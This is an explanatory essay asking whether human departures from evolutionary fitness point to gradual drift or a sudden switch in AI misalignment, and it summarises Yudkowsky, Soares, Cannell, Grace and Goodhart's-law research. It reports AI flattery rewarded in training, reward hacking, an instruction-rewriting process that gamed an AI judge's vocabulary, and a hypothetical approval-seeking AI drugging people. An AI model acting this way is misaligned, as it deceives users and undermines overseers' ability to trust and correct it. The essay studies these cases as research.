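# What human departures from evolutionary fitness suggest about AI misalignment: gradual drift or a switch in behaviour

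## The argument from human evolution to AI

In AI safety, the argument from human evolution treats the human species as a precedent for advanced AI. Natural selection, in which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more descendants, built human brains over millions of years. Yet humans use contraception, eat too much of foods that make them ill and often choose to have one child or none. Some writers on AI conclude that a process can produce a capable mind without giving it the aim the process was selecting for, and that companies training AI systems should expect the same. The argument is therefore a reason to think that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, will not happen by default.

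### What selection favours

Selection favours inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes compared with others, counting its effects on relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in the 1960s. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that he defined it as a sum of the effects an individual's behaviour has on reproduction, weighted by relatedness. A sister has a weight of one half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that this half refers to genes that vary within the species. The roughly 95% of genes that humans share with chimpanzees therefore does not make the two close relatives.

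The weights explain why animals sometimes help each other at a cost to themselves. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* sets out Hamilton's rule, under which a tendency to help spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. Suppose a woman has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more. The sisters' relatedness is one half, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of one, and genes that incline people to such help spread.

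A gene succeeds under natural selection by becoming more common relative to rival versions of the same gene. Suppose, ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance, that two versions each have 100 bearers. Bearers of the first leave 1.2 descendants each per generation, and bearers of the second leave 1.5. After ten generations the first version has about 620 bearers, six times as many as it started with, but it is losing under selection because its share of the population has fallen from half to under a tenth.

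Over many generations, this contest produces organisms that look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise their fitness, in the wording of *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. The "as if" is important because organisms need not know about Hamilton's sum for it to apply to them.

### Why people have drives and no wish to spread genes

A creature that knew about evolutionary fitness and cared about nothing else is possible in principle. Yudkowsky describes one in *Thou Art Godshatter*. It would eat because it had worked out that starving creatures leave no children, would give up sweets once they began to reduce its fitness, and would never have invented the condom. Selection did not produce this creature, mainly because of the order in which things happened.

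Animals had to eat and mate long before any animal could reason about descendants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use squirrels to illustrate this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. A squirrel that stored nuts as a plan for spreading its genes would need to understand winter, hunger, mating and how they are linked. A slight inborn urge to bury nuts requires no such understanding, and it was enough to raise an ancestral squirrel's chance of surviving the winter. Beavers are an even starker example, because they plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

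Many animals also learn, and learning needs a reward that follows soon after the act, but effects on fitness come far too late. Sugar eaten in autumn turns into fat, which carries the animal through the winter, and offspring follow the next summer, when no animal could connect them with the sugar. A sweet taste comes at once, so selection favoured genes that attached pleasure to sweetness. It also favoured genes that attached pleasure to sex, which led directly to offspring, and to status, which was more loosely linked to reproductive success. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these existing rewards. Planning for fitness itself would have required rebuilding the whole system of motives, and mutation and selection work by small changes. Human ancestors had no concept of fitness in any case. Mendel's work on heredity dates from the 1860s and Hamilton's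 from the 1960s, and by then, as *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* observes, people had long cared about other things.

Few people seem to have acquired the wish to maximise their fitness since. Sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas people with that wish would pay to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll, reported in the supplement's page on why AIs stray from their training, asking people whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes each. They valued the offer as equivalent to 21,739 ordinary children, dividing by 46, but the true figure is about twice that because a parent passes on 23 chromosomes to a child. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% declined, and only 30% would accept at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously. Yudkowsky's followers are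 an odd sample, and the question had a "shady superbeing" making the offer.

Several terms apply to both evolution and AI. The *target* is what a selection or training process favours, such as fitness for evolution or the makers' aims for AI. A *proxy* is something an organism or AI pursues that was correlated with the target in the situations that shaped it, as sweetness was with nourishment. A *drive* is an inherited motive that steers learning and choice. In the example from *Willpower, Human and Machine*, people inherit hunger but have to work out for themselves that there is cheese in the fridge. An agent's *policy* is its pattern of choices across the situations it meets. "Eat sweet things whenever they turn up" was a good policy for a forager. A *novel option* is a possible action that was absent, or too rare to matter, during that shaping, such as taking the contraceptive pill. A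 *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations that shaped an agent and those it now faces, such as the difference between a landscape where sugar is scarce and a supermarket. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate over evolution and AI, calls the human shift self-generated because people caused much of it by inventing things, including hormonal birth control, ice cream and video games.

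### From evolutionary psychology to AI

The biological half of the argument predates the worry about AI. In the 1980s and early 1990s, some researchers treated people as striving for fitness and looked for ways in which their current behaviour maximised reproduction. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) disagreed in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and an organism executes it in whatever surroundings it is in. In a further sentence, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot respond to an individual in a particular situation and so cannot tailor behaviour to it. *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds did track fitness,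 a person with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious.

Yudkowsky's short essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) is built around the quotation. It describes how a taste for chocolate can now lead someone to eat it, gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, which is the opposite of the effect that originally spread the taste. Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that people now do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band, because nobody calculates what would have done so, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate.

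By 2022, much of Yudkowsky's case about AI rested on the same point. *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, uses it in several entries. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little to improve its score on a formula called a loss function. Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact formula does not make that formula the model's goal, and he cites humans, the only general intelligence such a process has produced so far, as proof. He then gives a reason to expect a model's skills to carry over to new situations when its goals do not. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which experience corrects, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the target in every training case and differs elsewhere. From this he draws his central claim, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once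 capabilities start to generalize far."

He also claims that humans departed from evolutionary fitness late and quickly, when a burst of technology that included contraception overturned many ancestral assumptions at once. Farming, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year ascent, had not caused such a departure.

In a companion statement from the same year, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes at length, Soares expects some AI system to begin generalising well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and its good conduct to prove shallow "in the same stroke". He again cites humans as a precedent, since they invented condoms once they could reason about genetic fitness, rather than starting to eat and have sex for its sake. In a later post, *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separated two claims that critics had conflated. The first, which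 he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The second, which he grants is more open to argument, is that an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness would not bring about a particularly good future.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their best-known examples are foods. Evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet people crave ice cream and Doritos, as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). People also invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy or nutritional value. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to an AI trained to win human approval, which might drug people into expressing it once it had enough control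 over its environment. The economist Robin Hanson, who paraphrases the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), takes its main lesson to be unpredictability, since an observer who knows how a mind was trained can predict little about what it will want in other settings. An alien who knew what ancestral humans ate might have guessed that their descendants would crave bear fat with honey and salt rather than ice cream.

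Ice cream and sucralose are slightly different examples, though. Ice cream has more sugar and fat than anything our ancestors ate, so people who satisfy the old drive with it still get nourishment, but too much. Sucralose satisfies the drive without providing any nourishment.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human minds for a target, inclusive fitness.
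2. Given novel options, those minds stopped serving the target.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.

Therefore capable AI will depart from its makers' aims.

The first premise is the least contested, although writers disagree about what selection was favouring. In support of the third, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that gradient descent, like selection, strengthens whatever inner mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, whether or not the makers intended it. Their example is flattery by chatbots, which were often rewarded in training for pleasing users. They think this flattery is more like a squirrel's urge to bury nuts than a wish to help, because it persists with users who are sliding into psychosis. Critics reply that the two processes differ in important ways. Kraus, for example, notes that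 no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and change the tests.

Even if all three premises are granted, the argument generalizes from a single case. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and regards it as a reason to take the case more seriously. One precedent seems enough to support a warning about misalignment, but it is weak evidence that misalignment will happen.

The second premise has a different problem, which is that "stopped serving" can mean two things. It could mean falling short of the target, like a couple who have two children and might have raised five. It could also mean dropping the target without noticing, like the parents in a thought experiment from the book's supplement, *A lot of people want kids. So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, who gladly let doctors replace all the DNA in their children's cells with machinery that prevents disease.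 In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace looks at the species as it now stands and suggests that humanity is plausibly doing "astonishingly well" by selection's standard. Yudkowsky and Soares use language that fits both meanings. In one part of the supplement they expect human desires and fitness to "grow ever further apart", which sounds like a widening gap. In another they expect an AI's inner forces to find "a totally new equilibrium" in a new environment, which sounds like a jump.

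On the *small-angle reading*, behaviour still points roughly at the target, with a constant error whose effects grow with the agent's power. On this view, humans still mostly feed themselves and raise children, but modern technology has made an old inaccuracy more damaging to their fitness.

On the *regime-change reading*, behaviour switches past some threshold to a different policy that no longer serves the target. On this view, humans served fitness only while they lacked the means to satisfy their drives without doing so.

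If the error is constant, it is already present in weaker systems, where developers might find it through careful measurement and reduce it through training before the stakes rise. If behaviour switches at some threshold of capability, a long record of good conduct below the threshold is poor evidence about conduct above it. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *AGI Ruin* that problems which appear at high levels of intelligence may never show up at lower, safe ones. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect such a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems too powerful for humans to survive. Kraus thinks that without one, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

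## What a small angle and a change of regime are

Writers on evolution and AI seldom use the labels "small angle" and "change of regime". Most describe what happened to humans in whatever words suit their point. Placing a writer under either label is therefore an interpretation, and some would probably object.

Both readings concern an agent that pursues a proxy and gains power, meaning it can change its situation more. The agent's drives need not change in either reading. In the small-angle reading, the error is a constant angle θ, well under 90°, between the directions of the proxy and the target. In the regime-change reading, the agent's preferred policy changes at a threshold, which may be a level of power or the arrival of a new option. Past that threshold, further success at the proxy no longer brings the target.

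### A fixed error and growing power

Suppose an agent walks across a plain, following a proxy that lies at an angle θ to its target. If it walks a distance *R*, it gains *R* cos θ on the target and strays *R* sin θ to the side. For θ = 10° and *R* = 100, it gains about 98.5 and strays about 17.4. An agent ten times as powerful walks ten times as far, so it gains about 985 and strays about 174. At any angle below 90°, more power alone never reduces the gain on the target.

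The picture changes if straying does damage of its own. Suppose the damage is 0.1 times the square of the distance strayed.

| Distance *R* | Gain on the target | Straying | Damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 17.4 | 30.2 | 68.3 |
| 163 | 160.5 | 28.3 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| 327 | 322.0 | 56.8 | 322.4 | −0.4 |
| 400 | 393.9 | 69.5 | 482.5 | −88.5 |

The net gain peaks near *R* = 163 and turns negative near *R* = 327, yet the agent moves in the same direction at *R* = 400 as at *R* = 10. A fixed angle can therefore lead to a net loss without any switch of policy. The damage is hard to notice early, because at *R* = 10 it is only 3% of the gain. Halving the angle to 5° moves the peak to about *R* = 656, four times as far. A smaller angle lets the agent become more powerful before it does net harm, but any angle above zero will eventually cause it.

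The squared cost is arbitrary, but we can generally expect some cost because the proxy and the rest of the target often compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that works for a human who cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and a limit on users' attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective because the other two are hard to measure.

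Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four attributes reach 5 and the total rises to 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

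Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. They also show, roughly, that if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, then any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the human arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes it includes. Stopping the robot from affecting the missing attributes helps, and so does giving it a new objective at short intervals, so that it always works on what the human currently cares about most. The second remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Natural selection updates human drives over many generations, but people can transform their surroundings within one.

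### The same drives with a new option

A change of regime is easier to see in a choice between a few options than in a walk. Suppose a couple value sex at 10, a child at 3 and the work of raising the child at −5. Without contraception, sex will probably lead to a child, so it scores 10 + 3 − 5 = 8. Abstaining scores 0, so the couple choose sex and have children. Once contraception becomes available, sex without a child scores 10. The couple choose that and stop having children, although their values haven't changed.

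Nobody could have predicted the change by watching the couple. Suppose their neighbours do not care about sex at all but value a child at 13. For them, sex with a likely child scores 0 + 13 − 5, which is also 8, and abstaining scores 0. The two couples behave identically as long as those are the only options. When contraception arrives, it is worth nothing to the neighbours, so they go on having children. Only a new option could reveal that the neighbours wanted what selection favoured, while the first couple wanted something that came with it.

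*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes an equivalent condition in machine learning. It classes an error in a reward as harmful when a bad output scores higher on the proxy than the truly best output, because a system that maximises the proxy may then choose the bad one. The couple's 10 against 8 is an error of this type. It was always present in their drives, but it had no effect until an option that exploited it became available.

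The example is too stark in giving every child the same value. Suppose instead that successive children are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the couple, and that raising each one still subtracts 5. Without contraception, sex leading to each successive birth scores 13, 11, 9 and 7. These all beat abstaining, so the couple have four children. With contraception, they can have sex without a birth, which scores 10. Only the first two births score higher than that, so the couple stop at two.

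This result lies between the two readings. A single new option has halved the couple's births, which is a sudden switch in their behaviour. But they still want and have children, so they have not dropped the target altogether. Before contraception, the value of sex counted in favour of every birth. Now that they can have sex without having a child, they weigh only the value of the child against the cost of raising it. The number of children they have therefore depends on conditions that hardly mattered before. If raising a child cost 6.5 instead of 5, they would stop at one, and if it cost 3.5, they would have three.

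### How a small angle can produce a jump

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) connects the walk and the choice, which look like different kinds of case. Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise hard for it. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. When these frequencies are treated as coordinates, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies with no randomness. A reward is a direction in this space, and the best policy for it is the corner furthest in that direction.

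The agent now starts in the middle of a long, narrow room, 2 metres wide from west to east and 40 metres long from north to south. The target points 5° north of east and the proxy 5° south of east, so the angle between them is again 10°. At first the agent walks towards the east wall, and both scores rise to about 1.0 by the time it gets there. It can no longer go east, but it can still raise its proxy score by sliding south along the wall. When it reaches the south-east corner, its proxy score is 2.7 and its target score has fallen to −0.7.

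If the proxy had pointed 1° north of east, the agent would have slid north to the corner that is also best for the target. So a change of a degree or two that takes the proxy past due east moves the agent's final position 40 metres, from one corner to the other. Karwowski and colleagues show the same jump in a small problem with two situations and two actions, where the best policy switches from one corner to another when the angle between the rewards passes a critical value. More generally, they show that the true reward can begin to fall at a wall only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line running straight into the wall. Smaller errors are therefore safer, but no single angle is safe everywhere, because the critical value depends on the walls.

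To see how common the problem is, they ran 30,400 tests in simulated grids, trees and random environments, with pairs of rewards at varying angles. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Someone who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate, which is about 17% of that rate for 10°. The rule prevented every fall in their tests, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. These problems were small enough for a computer to solve exactly, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for large AI systems.

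In the room, the agent's angle of error never changes and its path has no gaps, but a slightly different angle can lead it to a very different destination. A small angle and a change of regime can therefore both describe the same agent. Whether a small error stays harmless depends partly on the limits the agent runs into, and nobody can work out those limits from the error alone.

### What kind of error the proxy has

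*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Causal failures arise when someone intervenes in a system, and adversarial failures arise when other agents have aims of their own. The other two kinds correspond roughly to a small angle and a change of regime.

In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the options with the highest proxy scores selects for luck as well as quality, so the goal rises by less than the proxy. This is close to the small-angle reading, but without the added loss. Manheim and Garrabrant give it no subtypes and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

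The extremal type arises when selection produces cases unlike the ordinary ones in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. It has two subtypes. In "model insufficiency", the proxy relies on a simplified relationship that is nearly right in the familiar range but wrong outside it. The walking example fits this subtype, because a straight line fitted to the first ten steps would miss the squared damage. In "change in regime", the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. The paper's example is an instrument that measures wind speeds correctly up to its design limit and reads too low above it.

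Their use of "regime" is narrower than the regime-change reading, which concerns the agent's behaviour. After the invention of sucralose, sweetness no longer means energy, which is a change of regime in their sense, but a person who always picks the sweeter of two drinks still follows the same rule. In the couple's case, contraception broke the link between sex and births, and the couple also changed their behaviour to take advantage of it.

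How badly a proxy fails under strong selection also depends on its rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is an independent discrepancy. They study how keeping only the options with the highest *M* affects *G*. If both *G* and *ξ* follow a normal distribution, huge discrepancies almost never occur, and stricter selection keeps raising *G*. If *G* has an upper limit and *ξ* follows a power law, huge discrepancies are rare but do occur. In that case, as selection gets stricter, *G* rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up no better than if the options had been picked at random. The discrepancy can have the same average size in both cases.

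For example, suppose 10,000 pupils sit an exam, and their marks depend on knowledge and a little luck. The ten with the highest marks know a great deal. If ten other pupils had stolen the answers, marks would still correlate almost perfectly with knowledge across the whole school, but those ten would have the highest marks.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit from this. When the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are not rare enough to ignore, selecting less than a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A correlation can be read as the cosine of an angle, so 10° corresponds to a correlation of 0.985 and a limit of about the top 18%.

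The paper also simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose taste the content can shift. The measure underestimates how addictive the content is. Among 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate with the highest measure scored 986.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion about training language models on human feedback, where a second model, the reward model, scores the answers. If the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, loosening the limits on optimisation can raise true quality indefinitely. If the errors have heavy tails, a system can receive a very high reward while being no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores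 mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

That doubt is important because the tail alone does not determine the outcome when the discrepancy and the goal are linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to come with low values of the goal. In that case, a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes and harm to the goal grows without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero.

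For humans, the tail result means that a drive can be a very good guide to fitness across nearly all the options people meet and still fail badly on the few they seek out most. Contraception has a very large discrepancy because it fully satisfies one drive and produces no births. People looked for it rather than coming across it at random.

### Drives, policy and outcome

People sometimes disagree about whether humans changed gradually or suddenly because one is looking at an agent's drives, another at its policy, and another at the outcome for the target. A single event can be gradual in one of these and abrupt in another.

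With contraception available and the cost of a child still at 5, the couple has no children if a first child is worth 4.9 to them, and their best option scores 10. If the child is worth 5.1, they have one, and their best option scores 10.1. The slight difference in their drive barely changes how satisfied they are, but it determines whether they become parents. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the general result for reinforcement learning. When the reward changes slightly, the best score an agent can achieve changes only slightly, but the best policy can jump wherever two actions are nearly tied. The jump disappears if the training also rewards some randomness in the agent's choices, because the agent then mixes its actions and shifts the mixture gradually as the reward changes. However, this also means it sometimes takes the worse action.

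Averaging over a population also smooths out jumps. Suppose that many couples value successive children at 8, 6, 4 and 2, and that the cost of raising a child is spread evenly across couples between 1 and 9. If couples have each child they value above its cost, they have two on average. If every couple's costs then rise by 0.1, the average falls to 1.95, because a few couples have one child fewer and the rest have the same number as before. A smooth curve of births over time is therefore compatible with sudden switches in individual behaviour.

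A small, constant error can also lead to an abrupt outcome. A ship that steers one degree off course is about one nautical mile from its intended position after sailing sixty. If there is a reef there, the ship hits it suddenly, even though its heading and the captain's intention never changed. An observer who judged by outcomes alone would mistake this for a change of regime.

### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any case, human or artificial, to find out which reading fits it better.

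The first question is about *direction*, or whether more of the proxy still brings more of the target. In the walking example it does up to *R* = 163 and does not afterwards. For the couple who use contraception, more sex brings no more births at all. Showing that proxy and target disagree somewhere is not enough, because they nearly always do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that if the set of possible policies is rich enough, any proxy of interest that is not equivalent to the target ranks at least one pair of policies the wrong way round. When the agent has only a finite list of policies, a safe proxy generally exists. We therefore need evidence about the options an agent actually has and how it ranks them. The answer is also a matter of degree. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish cases where the goal keeps rising after the measure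 has stopped being informative from cases where the goal stalls and cases where it falls to its minimum.

*Shape* is whether the change comes gradually or at a threshold, and it must be determined separately for drives, policy and outcome. "Threshold" can mean either a turning point on a smooth curve or a sudden jump. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, they call the peak the "hacking threshold", although the curve bends smoothly there, as the walker's net gain does at 163, and regular measurements would show it flattening first. No such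 flattening precedes the couple's switch. Some trained agents do show sudden transitions, including several under the nine flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022).

*Breadth* is how many behaviours change. The couple who stop at two children may feed, protect and educate them exactly as their grandparents would have done, so their behaviour has switched only in the choice that contraception affected. Soares expects an AI's good conduct to prove shallow "in the same stroke" as its abilities take off. That would be a broad switch, and a narrow one like the couple's is only weak evidence for it. Breadth also affects how much harm a gradual error can do, since a slight bias in a motive that guides everything may do more harm than a complete reversal in a single behaviour.

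The last test is *growth*, or how the gap between behaviour and target scales with power. When the walker's distance doubles from 100 to 200, the straying doubles from 17 to 35, while the damage quadruples from 30 to 121. The couple's shortfall is zero until contraception arrives, then complete, and further power doesn't increase it. Someone who measured a weak agent could predict a strong agent's straying quite well, but would underestimate the damage unless they noticed that it grows faster than the distance, and would see no sign of the couple's switch.

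The distance an agent has moved from its starting behaviour is also not a reliable guide to the gap. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the proxy may remain accurate after a large change, while a small change may reach a nearby error in it. In one case Wahi describes, an automatic process revised the written instructions for an AI system that looked for defects. The share of the system's explanations that passed an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions had it use vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

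## Which measure of fitness humans are judged by

All four tests compare an agent's behaviour with its target, and for humans the result depends on how one measures the target. Suppose a woman raises two children in a country where women raise three on average, although she could have raised six. The population grows by half each generation, so her species looks successful by headcount. But her genes' share of the next generation is a third lower than their share of her own, and she has raised only a third of the children she could have. If there are still people in a million years, her species will also look successful by how long it has lasted. All of these descriptions are accurate, and writers on AI have used each kind to decide whether humans still serve the target.

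### Counting people

Humans look most successful when fitness is measured by population size. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell defines fitness as roughly the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans at more than 10,000. The human population soared, even though minds capable of culture and technology might have ended the human line by choosing not to reproduce. Cannell counts only extinction or near-extinction as failure, because extinction is what people fear from AI.

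Cannell gives the reasoning in more detail in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the LessWrong user TekhneMakre. He argues that human brains pursue a complicated proxy for fitness that varies from person to person, and that for about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world mostly in the direction of that proxy. If the proxy had diverged badly from fitness, so much effort should have lowered the human score. The score rose enormously, so Cannell concludes that the mismatch had little effect. He adds that individuals' failure to reproduce proves nothing, since in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce.

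Cannell also notes that archaeologists have found no ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by relatives of the elephant, which might exist if intelligence tended to make species stop breeding. This is weak evidence. A commenter points out that there would also be no ruins if such intelligence hardly ever evolves, and Cannell acknowledges that only a surviving species could look for them.

TekhneMakre raises a more serious objection about why the human population grew. Technology makes a species powerful, and a powerful species will probably multiply for a time whatever its members want. Cannell replies that "for a time" assumes a future decline, when only the past counts as evidence. He is right that the decline is only a forecast. But technological power would explain the past growth just as well as human drives that reliably serve fitness.

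### A gene's share of the next generation

TekhneMakre's main reply is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not the size of the species, so a gene can spread while harming the whole species. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy of A in the population slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring.

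For example, suppose that individuals reproduce by copying themselves and leave 1.1 offspring each when nobody has gene A. Carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but A also reduces everyone's offspring in proportion to how common it is, by 30% when everyone has it. If 1% of the population carries A at the start, 99% do after about 96 generations. By then the population, which had been growing by 10% a generation, is shrinking by 15%. After another 50 generations, only one individual remains for every 4,000 alive at the start of those 50, and practically all the survivors carry A. Gene B slightly reduces its carriers' offspring compared with other individuals' but slightly increases everyone's, and selection eliminates it.

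One commenter on Cannell's essay thinks relative frequency cannot be the right measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and spread to all ten, would get a perfect score. Another commenter accepts that such a gene would count as perfectly fit, because selection has no foresight and no mechanism for avoiding extinction as such. Cannell answers that competition between groups and between species favours defences against genes that spread at the expense of everything around them. TekhneMakre agrees that this competition exists but attributes the vast majority of selection to competition between genes within a population.

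TekhneMakre also calls Cannell's measure a "retcon", meaning that it rewrites the beginning of a story to fit its end. Anyone who looks at what a search produced and then says that was the goal all along will never find a mismatch. Cannell answers that his measure could have shown one, since humans might have died out.

TekhneMakre has the better account of what selection favours, but we can't use a gene's share to judge whether humans are a success. The shares of rival versions of a gene always add up to 100%, so they measure how a particular gene or person is doing, but not how the species is doing. If some people have fewer children, the genes of those who have more gain share. A commenter on Cannell's essay makes this point about countries with low birth rates, expecting groups with more children to replace the rest.

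### The children a person could have had

TekhneMakre judges individuals by comparing the descendants they have with the descendants they could have had, given their opportunities. Most people do badly by this standard. Few men are eager to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children avoid conceiving any. In *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that most tyrants did not even try to use their power to have thousands of children.

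Cannell's counterexamples include men who have gone to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, a few of whom committed crimes to do so, and the nobles of past centuries, who cared intensely about their bloodlines. He also cites Elon Musk, who is on course to have many descendants without consciously aiming at fitness. TekhneMakre accepts the most prolific donors as real cases but rejects Musk, because he could have had far more children through sperm donation. The donors show that a human brain can want something close to fitness, though selection has evidently not made that wish common.

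The phrase "could have had" needs limits, though. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cannell argues that with so little power, a creature that tried to calculate how every act affected its fitness would fail miserably, and that good instincts work better. That is a fair objection to comparing people with a perfect calculator, but it doesn't explain why sperm banks have to pay donors, because donating takes hardly any calculation.

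The standard also rises as technology improves. Sperm banks greatly increased the number of children a man could have, so a man who behaves as his great-grandfather did now falls much further short of the standard. The gap on this measure can therefore widen without any change in behaviour.

Cannell also says people's reasons don't matter, because a person who dies young and a person who chooses to have no children leave the same number of descendants. The reasons indeed make no difference to the effect on gene frequencies. TekhneMakre replies that the choice matters because it shows what the person was trying to do, and the argument about AI is partly about what a trained agent will try to do.

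### Persistence

Grace's case for humanity uses a much broader idea of selection. Grace suggests that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours anything that tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. People may not be spreading their genes especially well, but Grace thinks they have a decent chance of reaching other galaxies and lasting for a very long time. Few things could do that, so it would be surprising if a collection of crude urges led there by accident. Grace also sees a large chance that people will ruin this prospect through some catastrophe.

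Several commenters replied that this redefines selection. In the biological sense, selection favours individuals who outdo their neighbours, even if they drive the whole group to extinction. The Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes between generations, has no term that rewards existence itself. Under the broad definition, almost nothing could count as failure either, since even a dead universe at a uniform temperature would be extremely persistent. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* accepts a similar conclusion about natural selection: "We can never be misaligned with it".

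Another reply, which holds however fitness is defined, is that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal. A species that cared only about music would want to survive so it could keep playing, and would want to settle other galaxies so it could play more. A species' persistence is therefore weak evidence about whether its goals match what evolution selected for. Likewise, an AI that outlived its makers and filled the galaxy would score very well on persistence, regardless of how it had treated them.

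### The traits that selection favoured

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, doubts that fitness was ever the target. Biologists calculate fitness to measure how strongly selection favours a trait, and selection favours different traits at different times. Dark peppered moths became common in English cities blackened by factory smoke because birds had trouble seeing them. When the air cleared, pale moths took over again.

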